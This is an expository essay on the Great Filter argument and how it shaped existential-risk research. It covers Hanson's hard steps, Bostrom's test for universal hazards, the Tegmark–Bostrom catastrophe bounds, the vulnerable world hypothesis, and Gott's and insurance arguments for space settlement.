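# The Great Filter argument in existential-risk research: its influence and its decline

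## The Great Filter argument and what it first recommended

The Great Filter is whatever makes it extremely improbable that a given piece of dead matter will give rise to a lasting civilization that spreads visibly through space. In *The Great Filter*, an essay first put online in 1996, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that such a filter must exist because the universe is vast and old, yet nothing in it except Earth looks inhabited. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a galaxy full of colonies must be far harder than it seems. If the hard step lies in the distant past, for example at the origin of life, humanity has already been lucky enough to get past it. If it lies ahead, something stops nearly every civilization at about the stage humanity has now reached.

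The chance that the Great Filter lies ahead interested people who study existential risk. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes both extinction and survival in a state from which humanity can never recover. It doesn't include a conventional world war, however terrible, because people could rebuild afterwards.

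Writers on existential risks used the filter argument to support a fear of hazards that nobody has yet described, the case for settling other planets, and the hope that Mars would turn out to be lifeless. Its effect on their research and on funding is harder to establish. In *Great Filter, 20 Years On*, written twenty years after he introduced the phrase, Hanson counted about 300,000 web pages that used it and 45 academic citations of his essay. He attributed the press coverage mostly to luck and said that the academics who kept working in the area mostly ignored him.

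### The Great Silence

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked over lunch where everybody was. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, summarize the argument that Michael Hart and Frank Tipler later built on his question. Crossing the Milky Way takes something like 100 million years even in slow ships, and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old. Any spacefaring species has therefore had time to reach Earth many times over, yet no one has found a trace of one here. David Brin (1983), in *The Great Silence*, named this lack of evidence the "Great Silence".

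Mills and colleagues use "Fermi paradox" for the absence of visitors on Earth and "Great Silence" for the failure to find technological life elsewhere. Hanson used both names for the same fact, and *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) also treats them as interchangeable. The distinction matters little to the filter argument, because a civilization that filled the galaxy would be present both on Earth and elsewhere. Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014) gives a serviceable definition, "the absence of signals or observable artifacts".

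The absence of signals is weaker evidence than the absence of artifacts, though. According to Mills and colleagues, most people who work on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, are not puzzled by their lack of success, because they have searched so little of the space of possible signals. That is a fair reply to anyone who concludes that the galaxy is empty because radio telescopes have detected nothing. It is a weaker reply to Hanson, who relied mainly on the absence of large-scale engineering, such as dismantled planets, rebuilt stars, or a galaxy that looks managed.

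### Why somebody should have spread, and why it would show

Hanson's premise about behaviour requires only that a few members of a civilization want to expand, and that their society is competitive enough to let people hold unusual views and act on them. Most of humanity's descendants might prefer to stay at home, fear competition from the colonists, or wish to leave the universe in its natural state, but he argued that some would still go. His historical example was imperial China, which closed itself to exploration for a time while its competitors in Europe explored instead. Even people who retreated into virtual reality would want more matter and energy to run their computers, and would have reason to spread out to protect themselves from local disasters.

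The premise has an exception, since a society could prevent all expansion by controlling childbearing, economic growth and the spread of ideas everywhere. Hanson thought this would take a strong and fairly undemocratic world government. But it would explain the silence only if practically every civilization ended up that way.

He thought slow, self-sufficient starships were already nearly feasible for a rich enough society, and that small self-reproducing probes would be possible within a few centuries. He gave humanity's descendants a better than one in a thousand chance of reaching an "explosion" within a million years. By this he meant expansion at close to the speed of light, first through the galaxy and then beyond it. Once the settled region was too large for any single disaster, such as a supernova, to destroy, only another expanding civilization should stop it. If one colony failed,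 others would try again.

Hanson argued that colonists change the places they use, and that many of these changes would be visible from far away. A small amount of nuclear waste dropped into a star alters its spectrum. Solar collectors built from a star's asteroids would alter its light, and a shell of collectors around the star (a Dyson sphere) would do so drastically. Yet nobody has dismantled Jupiter or the sun, or rebuilt most of the asteroid belt, and astronomers explain nearby stars and other galaxies very well by lifeless physical processes.

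Hanson doubted that aliens have left this region alone as a nature preserve. He accepted that some groups might do this in some places, but found it much harder to believe that they would do it in most places, because each additional preserve yields less new information and unused resources attract poachers. The whole Milky Way is also unlikely to be a preserve among rebuilt galaxies, because it looks like its neighbours. He concluded that no civilization has started a lasting explosion anywhere in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now (he set the cut-off at a million years ago).

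### Nine stages and one inequality

Hanson then listed the stages that he thought led from an ordinary star to a visible expansion:

1. A suitable star system, with organic compounds
2. Something that reproduces itself, such as the molecule RNA
3. Simple single cells
4. Complex single cells, such as those with a nucleus
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Organisms made of many cells
7. Animals with big brains that use tools
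8. Humanity's present stage
9. A colonization explosion

Hanson did not claim that the list was complete, but *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) still uses the same nine steps. One objection is that evolution branches, so a single line of stages ignores other routes to intelligence. Hanson replied that other routes make the puzzle worse, because if there are more ways to succeed, each must be harder. *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* (2012) calls the whole theory "highly speculative" but offers a mathematical argument that the branching objection has no force.

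The cleanest statement of the inference comes from two researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*. Let N be the number of planets in the observable universe that could support life. Let p be the chance that such a planet produces a civilization at humanity's present level, and let q be the chance that a civilization at that level goes on to become visible across the universe. The expected number of visible civilizations is the product of the three. Astronomers see none, so the product should not be much above one:

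N × p × q ≲ 1

"Not much above one" is a claim about probability. If the expected number were ten, and planets succeeded or failed independently, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000.

The past filter is everything that makes p small, and the future filter is everything that makes q small. N is perhaps 10^22, so the product pq must be about 10^-22 or less, but the inequality does not determine how small each factor is. If one suitable planet in a hundred produces a civilization like ours, then some 10^20 such civilizations have arisen and none has become visible, so q can hardly exceed 10^-20. If p is one in a trillion, ten billion have arisen, and q is at most about 10^-10. The absence of visible civilizations puts no limit on q only if p is as low as around 10^-22.

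The argument is known for its unwelcome implication that the easier the past steps were, the worse humanity's prospects are. Hanson wrote that evidence of extraterrestrials, which people usually welcome, would probably be bad news, though valuable, and Bostrom based a 2008 essay on this point. The question has not changed since. In *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, Hanson (2021) again took the total size of the filter as given and asked how much of it remains ahead.

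A small q does not necessarily mean that humanity is in danger, for two reasons. First, the inequality limits an average over all civilizations, so it applies to humanity only if humanity is roughly typical. Verendel and Häggström make their reading conditional on accepting q as a guide to our own prospects. Second, every failure to expand lowers q, including harmless ones. Hanson pointed out that if fast travel between the stars is impossible, humanity would have good chances of surviving but little prospect of leaving the solar system. He also considered that the universe might be much smaller than it looks, or that the best way to use a star might leave its appearance unchanged. Any of these possibilities would shrink the filter or explain it away without a catastrophe. He thought them less plausible than hard steps in evolution, but he did not rule them out.

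Humanity passed all the past steps, but this seems to reveal little about how hard they were, and therefore about p. The reason is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when the thing under study affects whether anyone is there to observe it. Anders Sandberg, in *Observer selection effects*, illustrates it with the wartime statistician Abraham Wald, who studied bullet holes in returning aircraft and advised putting armour where there were none, because planes hit in those places had not come back. Life on Earth is in the position of a returning plane. Every species that can wonder about its origins has passed every step, whether that is common or happens once in 10^22 tries. Verendel and Häggström therefore leave humanity's existence out of their data, though they admit that whether they should is unsettled.

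Hanson distinguished his reasoning from the doomsday argument of the physicist J. Richard Gott and the philosopher John Leslie, which starts from a person's place in the order of human births and uses no astronomical evidence. Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument*, works through an example of Leslie's version. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and that one initially gives the smaller total a 5% chance. Someone alive today is roughly the 60 billionth human. For a person drawn at random from everyone who will ever live, that exact rank is a thousand times more likely under the smaller total, so Bayes' theorem raises its chance from 5% to about 98%. The argument depends on treating oneself as a random draw from all humans, an assumption Hanson (1998) rejected in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*. In his toy model, the assumption raised the chance of early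 doom from one third to 72%, and the chance fell back to one third once he allowed that "I" might have been any patch of matter, including rocks. He wrote that humanity might well face doom soon, but that this argument was no reason to think so. He claimed that the filter argument depends much less on such auxiliary assumptions. That is fair for the filter's total size but less clearly true of its location, which again raises the question of what to infer from one's own existence.

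### Eleven steps at a factor of one hundred

Hanson asked whether evolution could account for so large a filter, building on the work of the physicist Brandon Carter. Carter had argued in 1983 that human origins depended on one or two steps so hard that they would normally take longer than the sun's lifetime. Hanson distinguished what he called discrete steps, which get a single chance, from trial-and-error steps, which life can keep attempting. Whether a planet forms around the right sort of star is a discrete step. A trial-and-error step is like guessing a combination, where a failed attempt doesn't change the chance of succeeding later.

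He illustrated the trial-and-error kind with locks. Someone has one hour to open five locks in order by guessing. The locks have from one to five dials with ten numbers each, so opening them would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and nearly every attempt fails. In the rare attempts that succeed, the two easy locks take about their usual time. The third takes 0.20 hours on average, and the fourth and fifth take 0.24 hours each, although the fifth is ten times as hard as the fourth. So a survivor cannot tell how hard a hard step was from how long it took. In this model, hard steps should still be spread fairly evenly through the available time.

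Hanson thought that the fossil record showed roughly this pattern, with about five comparable intervals between major changes since the Earth formed. After allowing for complications, such as the rise of oxygen, which probably delayed the spread of complex cells, he estimated a typical gap of 0.3 billion years and some seven to nine hard steps. These steps are the hard trial-and-error problems that evolution had to solve on the way from the first life to language, and they are separate from the nine stages listed earlier.

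He added two discrete steps to the roughly nine trial-and-error steps: getting the right planet around the right star at the beginning, and humanity either succeeding or destroying itself at the end. If each of the eleven steps cuts the number of candidates by a factor of 100, together they cut it by a factor of 100^11, or 10^22. That is ten times the "billion trillion" stars (10^21) of his main text, and it matches the 10^22 in his technical appendix. A factor of 100 means a one percent chance of success for a discrete step. For a trial-and-error step, it means an expected time of about thirty billion years, a hundred times the typical gap.

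If the filter is divided equally among the steps, the last step, which humanity now faces, therefore has a one percent chance of success. This figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, since it comes from an even split among steps whose real difficulties nobody knows. Hanson said outright that the filter need not be spread evenly.

The one percent figure is sensitive to both the difficulty and the number of the steps. If the ten past steps each had a factor of 158 instead of 100, they would cover the whole 10^22 and leave nothing for the future. The expected time for each biological step would then be about 47 billion years instead of 30 billion, a difference that biologists could not measure. Mills and colleagues, who doubt that any of the steps were intrinsically hard, drew a working list of five candidates from the literature: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex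 cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. With these five biological steps instead of nine, plus Hanson's two discrete ones, each of the seven needs a factor of about 1,400, and an equal share would put humanity's chance at about 1 in 1,400.

Hanson's own opinion was more optimistic than his even split. He thought that most of the filter probably lay in the biological evolution of life and intelligence, which he regarded as the steps people understand least. He considered it possible, though unlikely, that nuclear war or ecological disaster spares only one in a million worlds at our stage. Even that would account for a factor of only 10^6 and leave 10^16 unexplained. So the essay that introduced the future filter did not claim that most of the filter lay ahead. The future filter was still a worry because a factor of 10^6, though tiny beside 10^22, would be fatal to almost every civilization that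 met it.

### What followed if the filter lay ahead

Hanson's practical advice was cautious and conditional. If people could not find past steps that were improbable enough, they would have to consider that a substantial part of the filter was still to come. They should then look for scenarios that might keep humanity from ever expanding, such as nuclear war or ecological collapse, and take them especially seriously, because the silence would mean that at least one was much more probable than it looked. He referred readers to a 1996 book by Leslie for a list of such scenarios.

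He went on to measures that might be worth their cost:

- People might take extra care to protect ecosystems, even at substantial expense to economic growth.
- They might be especially cautious about physics experiments that could destroy the world.
- They might give much higher priority to projects like Biosphere 2, the sealed artificial ecosystem in Arizona, which might allow some people to survive a great disaster.

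The caution about physics covers several kinds of accident, and the silence can be evidence about all of them except a collapse of the vacuum. If experimenters on other worlds regularly destroyed their own planets, say by making a small black hole, astronomers would see a sky without colonies, as they do. In a vacuum collapse, space itself drops to a lower energy state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, as Sandberg notes, so nobody could see it coming, and nobody would remain in the places it had reached. Hanson's appendix sets such cases aside by assuming that the universe has survived in its familiar state.

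Nuclear war comes first on the list but fits the argument imperfectly. To count as part of the filter, a disaster must prevent expansion for good, and in 1998 Hanson described a collapse that left nothing to rise from the ashes. A later post on his blog, *Two Types of Future Filters*, acknowledges that events that end civilization or kill all humans are far easier to imagine than events that end all life on Earth. It also estimates that life on Earth has about 1.5 billion years left. The 1998 essay gave its advice on nuclear weapons without settling whether a war that killed every human would also prevent a successor species from evolving.

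Hanson also recommended research. People could find out whether such sacrifices were needed only by learning how hard the past steps had been, so he wanted biologists, astronomers, physicists and social scientists to study the filter together. He supported SETI because a signal would be a warning and continued failure to find one would be good news, whereas its advocates spoke of what humanity might learn from a message.

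Very little in Hanson's list of dangers was new. Bostrom reports that Leslie had hoped the doomsday argument would persuade people to pursue nuclear disarmament, watch for asteroids, take care with high-energy physics and prepare for weapons based on nanotechnology. Leslie's list overlaps heavily with Hanson's because both drew on hazards that were already familiar, although they reasoned from different evidence and Hanson rejected Leslie's argument. Hanson added a reason to suspect that some danger, whether or not anyone had listed it, was much worse than it looked.

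## Hazards that are unknown or would strike every civilization

Bostrom (2008) argues in *Where Are They?* that a hazard is a plausible Great Filter only if it could destroy virtually all sufficiently advanced civilizations, so a large chance of destroying humanity is not enough. Disaster planners usually ask how likely each disaster is and how many people it would kill. Explaining why we see no sign of other civilizations requires asking how often a given disaster would happen to any civilization, anywhere.

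A hazard can explain why we see no other civilizations only if it stops all of them, because we would see even one that survived and expanded. Bostrom calculated that self-reproducing probes traveling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years. At a hundredth of the speed of light, they would take perhaps twenty million.

A filter of 10^22, the size used earlier, is 22 factors of ten. A hazard that kills 90 percent of civilizations accounts for one of them and leaves 21 unexplained. The table shows how slowly the factors accumulate in the earlier example, where ten billion civilizations have reached humanity's level.

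| Share of civilizations destroyed | Factors of ten supplied | Survivors out of ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.3 | 5 billion |
| 90 percent | 1 | 1 billion |
| 99.9 percent | 3 | 10 million |
| All but one in a million | 6 | 10,000 |
| All but one in ten billion | 10 | 1 |

A hazard that fails the test can therefore still be dangerous. A 90 percent chance of extinction would be an emergency for the people facing it, but it would explain almost nothing about why we see no other civilizations.

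The test is less strict than it sounds, for two reasons. Bostrom applied it to one hazard at a time, but hazards can combine. Ten separate hazards that each destroyed 90 percent of the civilizations reaching them would together leave one survivor in ten billion, although none would pass the test alone. The meaning of "virtually all" also depends on how hard the past steps were. If only about a hundred civilizations have ever reached our level, a hazard that destroyed 99 percent of them would leave about one.

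### Bad luck and temporary collapse

Bostrom ruled out asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions as the Great Filter because they strike at random. Even if they destroyed many civilizations, some would escape by luck, and some of those could go on to settle the galaxy.

The arithmetic supports this view. If disasters arrive at random at a steady average rate, the chance of escaping them all falls to one in ten billion only after about 23 times the average interval. The impact linked to the extinction of the dinosaurs happened about 65 million years ago. If, for illustration, similar impacts came every 65 million years on average, a civilization would have to stay on its home planet for about 1.5 billion years, doing nothing about asteroids, before its chance of escape became that small. In his 2002 survey, Bostrom thought that people who saw an impact coming early enough would have a good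 chance of diverting the asteroid with a nuclear-armed rocket.

Collapses followed by recovery, such as those of Rome and the Maya, fail as filters for another reason. A collapse might delay a civilization by a thousand years, which is trivial when some planets are billions of years older than Earth. Even a civilization that collapsed a thousand times and lost ten thousand years each time would be delayed by only ten million years, and could still have reached Earth long ago.

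A collapse can be a candidate for the filter unless someone recovers from it. Bostrom's 2002 survey also considers a society that uses up its easily reached coal, oil and minerals, loses its technology, and then cannot rebuild. He thought permanent stagnation of this general kind much less probable than sudden extinction. But any civilization that industrialized by using up its best deposits would face the same trap, whereas an asteroid impact depends on luck, so resource depletion is a stronger candidate in that respect.

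### A technology that everyone finds

Bostrom thought the most likely candidates for a future filter were hazards that arise from technological discovery. There might be some technology that virtually every advanced civilization eventually discovers and that leads almost all of them to disaster. Luck matters less with such a technology than with asteroids, because the laws of nature that make the technology possible are the same everywhere.

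For a dangerous technology to be the Great Filter, nearly every civilization must discover it, and it must destroy nearly all that do. If one civilization in a hundred never discovers it, at least one in a hundred escapes, however deadly the technology is, so it can reduce the number of surviving civilizations by a factor of at most 100. Civilizations must also discover it before they have settled many distant stars.

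Of the hazards people had already described, a physics experiment that destroys its planet comes closest to meeting these conditions. It requires no war or malice, and any sufficiently curious species might perform it. Bostrom had worked on the probability of such accidents with the physicist Max Tegmark.

### Tegmark and Bostrom's bound

Tegmark and Bostrom published a brief communication in *Nature* in 2005 and set out their method in an extended version. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) starts from fears about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Collisions there might in theory trigger a collapse of the vacuum, create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind. An earlier safety report had argued that if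 such events were possible, natural collisions between cosmic rays would trigger them far more often than the collider would.

Tegmark and Bostrom argued that the Earth's survival through nearly four billion years of cosmic rays does not show that the danger is small. Because of the observation selection effect, observers can only find themselves where such events have not happened, so we would see a surviving Earth even if these events sterilized a typical region of space every 10,000 years. To estimate the danger, Tegmark and Bostrom needed evidence that did not depend on our own survival.

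For black holes and strangelets, they looked at objects whose destruction humanity would have survived and noticed. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has imploded in 4.6 billion years. If one had, astronomers would detect its mass from its pull on the others. Many stars are more than 10 billion years old, and a star would capture dangerous particles more readily than a planet would.

A vacuum collapse escapes this method, because nobody could see one coming. Here Tegmark and Bostrom used the date at which the Earth formed. Let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time t after the Big Bang, and let τ be the average time before a catastrophe destroys a given region of space. The formation dates that observers find for their own planets should then follow

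f\*(t) ∝ f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

The exponential is the chance that the region has survived until t. The time that observers take to evolve after their planet forms does not affect the comparison between planets, because it multiplies the exponential by the same factor for every formation date. If τ were a billion years, the exponential would be about 60 times smaller for a planet formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, as the Earth was, than for one formed after 5 billion. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers would therefore live on planets much older than ours. Using an existing model of planet formation, Tegmark and Bostrom ruled out a τ below 2.5 billion years with 95 percent confidence, and below 1.1 billion with 99.9 percent confidence.

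Their main result is thus an upper limit of about one sterilizing catastrophe per billion years, or roughly a one in ten million chance per century. They relied on the Brookhaven report's claim that natural collisions would trigger disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would, and so put the annual risk from accelerators below 10^-12.

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent criticized the *Nature* version in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005). He pointed out that most of the catastrophes in question can strike a planet only once it exists. A stray strangelet, for example, is unlikely to stay in a region until a solar system forms there. If such catastrophes come at a constant rate, planets that formed early and late have the same chance of surviving their first few billion years, so the rate cannot be inferred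 from the Earth's formation date. This objection is right, but it does not apply to vacuum collapse, which destroys a region whether or not a planet has formed there. In the extended version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent among those who found loopholes in their first draft, and they need the formation date specifically for vacuum collapse.

Kent also disputed the figure for accelerators. He wrote that, on sufficiently conservative assumptions, the Brookhaven analysis shows only that natural disasters would be ten times as frequent as artificial ones, not a thousand times. He also denied that a risk of 10^-12 is reassuringly small when the loss includes every future generation. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on how to judge improbable risks with very high stakes, cautions that the repaired argument relies on anthropic reasoning and a complex model of planet formation. The bound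 is useful, but the possibility of an error in either could matter more than the stated one-in-a-thousand chance that the bound is wrong.

If the estimated maximum rate of natural sterilizing catastrophes is roughly right, they cannot be a major future filter. At that rate, they would remove about 0.1 percent of civilizations over a million years, and about 2 percent over the twenty million years that slow probes would need to cross the galaxy. Physics experiments that repeat what cosmic rays already do are no more plausible as a filter.

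The bound leaves two large gaps. It does not cover natural disasters that could kill every human without permanently sterilizing the planet, or dangers that begin with a technology, such as Tegmark and Bostrom's examples of nuclear annihilation, engineered microorganisms and nanotechnology. Nor does it cover an experiment with no counterpart in nature. Bostrom had warned in 2002 that future experiments might combine conditions in ways that cosmic rays do not.

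### From the known list to an unknown hazard

The other dangers Bostrom listed in 2008 include nuclear war, engineered disease, future weapons, destructive artificial intelligence and a permanent totalitarian world government. Most of them seem unlikely to strike every civilization. Whether a species fights a nuclear war depends on its politics, temperament and luck, and all three seem unlikely to go wrong in billions of separate cases. Hanson guessed pessimistically that one world in a million might survive nuclear war and ecological disaster, but that still left most of the filter unexplained.

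It is a short step from there to suspecting something that nobody has thought of. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The Great Filter lies ahead, so something stops nearly every civilization like ours.
2. No hazard that anyone has described is universal enough to do this.
3. Humanity should therefore look for a hazard that nobody has described.

Bostrom came close to making this argument in 2008. He wrote that there are probably existential risks "that we have not yet thought of". His reason was that people had conceived of many of the known ones only in recent decades. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but it doesn't depend on the apparent absence of alien civilizations.

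The conclusion depends on the first line's assumption that the filter lies ahead. Without it, the lack of a universal hazard on the list supports the opposite conclusion equally well. Perhaps nobody can find a future filter because there isn't one, and the hard steps are in the past.

Ruling out the known hazards makes an unknown one more likely, but it also makes a past filter more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone assigns a 50 percent probability to a past filter, 40 percent to a future filter that is a known hazard, and 10 percent to a future filter that is unknown. If they become convinced that no known hazard is universal enough, they drop the 40 percent, and the other two probabilities rise to about 83 and 17 percent. The probability of an unknown universal hazard has risen from 10 percent to 17, but the probability that any filter lies ahead has fallen from 50 percent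 to 17.

Ruling out known candidates for the filter makes an unknown one more likely than before. Someone who already had strong reasons to think the filter lies in the future, such as evidence that life and intelligence arise easily, should take this seriously. But the failure to detect other civilizations doesn't provide those reasons by itself. In 2002 Bostrom observed that what biologists know of evolution is consistent with a past filter, and concluded that filter arguments "cannot tell us very much" about humanity's prospects, although they may give subtle hints.

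The inference also gives little guidance to anyone who accepts it. It suggests that the hazard is probably technological and arrives before a civilization spreads among the stars. It also suggests that the precautions intelligent beings readily think of rarely work. Some of the lost civilizations presumably had thinkers who noticed the empty sky, worried about unknown dangers and persuaded others to take care. If the filter is ahead of us, nearly all of those civilizations failed anyway.

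### Unforeseen hazards without the filter

Existential-risk researchers had reasons to worry about unforeseen hazards apart from the Great Filter. Bostrom's 2002 survey sorts existential risks into four groups and includes an entry for "something unforeseen" in each. Among the causes of sudden extinction, which he ranked very roughly by probability, this entry is seventh of eleven, above natural disease and asteroids. He justifies it on the grounds that future science may reveal new ways of destroying the world. He discusses the Fermi paradox separately, as one of several indirect checks on the total risk.

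Karim Jebari of the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm made the longest case for guarding against unforeseen causes of extinction. *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy* (Jebari, 2015) borrowed the term "black swan" from the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who uses it for rare, high-impact events outside normal expectations. Jebari thought it arrogant to suppose that the few scholars in the field had already listed every way humanity could end. He also cited Taleb's view that black swans become more common and more severe as the world grows more interconnected and technology speeds up.

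Jebari took his remedy from safety engineering. Engineers who build a nuclear power plant expect it to fail in some way they haven't predicted, so they give up some performance to protect against their own mistakes. One method is the safety factor. If calculations show that a bridge can carry 100 tons, its operators might allow only 50, or even 10. Another method is a series of barriers, each sufficient by itself and as different as possible from the rest, like the moat, high walls and boiling oil of a medieval fortress. Neither method requires knowing what will go wrong. Jebari suggested that humanity's large and scattered population already works as a safety factor, and he proposed permanently occupied underground refuges as a barrier.

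None of this relies on the Great Filter. Jebari cites Hanson for a proposal to forecast catastrophes by selling rights to places in shelters, not for the Great Filter argument. He also includes an attack by extraterrestrials among the disasters that call for building a refuge underground, and someone reasoning from an empty galaxy would not obviously worry about such an attack.

His black swans also differ from the kind of hazard we would infer from the silence. He describes them as stochastic, and Bostrom's test excludes random disasters. One of his examples is a nuclear war that has unexpected effects because volcanoes happen to be unusually active at the time. That could destroy humanity without anything similar ever happening on another planet. Barriers make sense against such an event because humanity might well be the first to face it and needs to survive only one piece of bad luck.

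Bostrom returned to dangerous discoveries in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, no institution can reliably solve global problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

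This resembles the technology in Bostrom's 2008 essay that nearly every civilization discovers and almost none survives, but the 2019 paper supports the idea with examples from Earth. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He also considers weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first, and a version of global warming in which many small, profitable acts together cause a catastrophe. His example of an accident is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because its designers wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. A similar mistake in the earlier calculation of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere might have ended life on Earth.

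Bostrom does not appeal to the Great Filter or the Fermi paradox in the paper, and he cites his work with Tegmark only as part of the literature on accelerator accidents. He knew the filter argument well and could have offered the lack of any sign of other civilizations as evidence that black balls exist. He gives no reason for leaving it out, but he may have been asking a different question. He counts as devastation any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. That threshold is low enough to be relevant to policy on surveillance and world government, but far too low to explain why we see no other civilizations, because the surviving 85 percent could rebuild.

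Bostrom defined a stronger version, in which existential catastrophe is the default outcome, but set it aside. Even that version would explain the silence only if almost no civilization developed the preventive policing and global governance that he thought could keep a vulnerable world safe. He did not claim that this failure would be so common. He left open whether the ordinary hypothesis is true, and added that civilization would not necessarily be doomed if it were.

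## Space settlement and refuges as protection against extinction

A self-sufficient settlement on another planet would protect humanity even against an unforeseen disaster, as long as the disaster stayed on Earth. Writers have given three separate reasons for building one. J. Richard Gott based his argument on when in human history we happen to live. The ordinary insurance argument is that people in several places are harder to wipe out than people in one. The filter argument is that we see no alien civilizations, and this may be because civilizations that stay on one planet die there. Advocates often mix these reasons, sometimes within one interview, but each depends on different evidence.

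### Gott's argument from a typical moment

In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalled visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and wondering how long it would last. He assumed only that his visit came at no special point in the wall's life. He therefore had a 50 percent chance of seeing it during the middle half of its existence, in which case its remaining life would be between a third of its age and three times its age, or two and two-thirds to 24 years. The wall fell 20 years after his visit.

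In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), Gott used a 95 percent range instead. At one end of the range, only a fortieth of the thing's life has passed. At the other, only a fortieth remains. Its future duration t_f and its past duration t_p should therefore satisfy

t_p / 39 < t_f < 39 × t_p

*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, and from this Gott estimated that it will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Mammal species last about two million years on average, so he thought that humans who stayed on Earth would probably die out on about the same timescale as other mammals.

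The urgency comes from applying the formula to spaceflight. By 1993 people had been flying in space for 32 years, so the formula predicted that human spaceflight would last between 10 months and 1,248 years more. Even 1,248 years is short compared with the age of the species. Gott feared that people would stop flying before they had settled anywhere else, and would then be stuck on Earth until something killed them. He pointed out that the Egyptians had stopped building pyramids and that China had abandoned its great sea voyages.

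*Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) also estimates the chance of settlement. Everyone alive was born on the first planet to have humans on it. If that is a typical position among all the planets where humans will ever be born, the chance that there will be at least N such planets is 1/N. This gives a 50 percent chance of at least two planets and a 10 percent chance of at least ten. Gott had earlier put the chance of settling the whole galaxy at about one in a billion, because if that happened, everyone alive today would be among the first billionth of all humans.

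Gott tested the formula on the 313 heads of state and government who were in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. It was right in 295 of the 312 cases decided so far, or 94.55 percent. The formula works across a large mixed group, but someone with more information can often make a better prediction in a particular case. For Bill Clinton, the formula predicted between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Using the constitution and the records of earlier presidents, Gott narrowed the range to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton left after 2,795. Gott defended using the formula for humanity on the grounds that nobody has records of other intelligent species. But people do know something about what might kill them, and the formula doesn't use that knowledge.

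The formula also predicts a longer future for human spaceflight the longer it has already lasted. When human spaceflight was 45 years old, the formula gave it an even chance of lasting another 45, and Gott proposed founding a Mars colony within that time. Human spaceflight is now about 65 years old, so the formula gives it an even chance of lasting another 65.

Gott reasoned from our being on our home planet that a significant fraction of all intelligent observers must be on theirs. He offered this as the reason no extraterrestrials have colonized us, rather than using the Great Silence as evidence of danger. Centauri Dreams' *Odds on the Human Future* (2007) quotes the journalist John Tierney, who noticed that, on Gott's argument, a typical civilization might work through the same reasoning, realize that it must settle other planets to survive, and go extinct anyway.

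### How much safety extra settlements buy

The insurance argument needs no assumption about whether our place in history is typical. Suppose that local disasters give each settlement, Earth included, a 10 percent chance of destruction over some period, and that these disasters strike independently. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance of a common-cause hazard, meaning one that destroys all human settlements together, however far apart they are. With n settlements, the chance of losing every one is

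0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1^n

| Self-sufficient settlements | Chance of losing all of them | Gain from the last one added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | – |
| 2 | 5.95% | 8.55 points |
| 3 | 5.10% | 0.86 points |
| 4 | 5.01% | 0.09 points |

These probabilities are invented, but the total risk can't fall below the common-cause hazard whatever numbers one chooses. In this example, most of the benefit comes from the second settlement. Once two exist, halving the common-cause hazard would reduce the total risk by about 2.5 percentage points, nearly three times as much as building a third.

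The common-cause hazard matters even more over long periods. Suppose that the same risks recurred every century and that survivors always replaced any settlement they lost. If humanity lived only on Earth, it would have a 79 percent chance of extinction within a thousand years. Three settlements would reduce this to 41 percent, almost all of it from the common-cause hazard.

Gott wrote that one colony might "as much as double our long term survival prospects", because it would give humanity two chances. In this model, a second settlement multiplies the chance of survival by 2 − s, where s is a single settlement's chance of surviving its local disasters. The chance nearly doubles only if s is close to zero. If s is 90 percent, the chance rises by a tenth, from 85.5 to about 94 percent. Gott's figure is therefore much too high for someone who thinks Earth will probably survive the period in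 question, though it is right for someone who expects each planet to fail eventually.

Real hazards are harder to sort into those that would strike one planet and those that would strike both. A large asteroid would hit only one. Vacuum decay would destroy both. A hostile artificial intelligence that could travel through space would also threaten both, although the astronomer Michael Garrett has proposed settling other planets before advanced AI arrives. A disease could stay on one planet or spread to both, but most infections would become apparent during an eight-month voyage to Mars.

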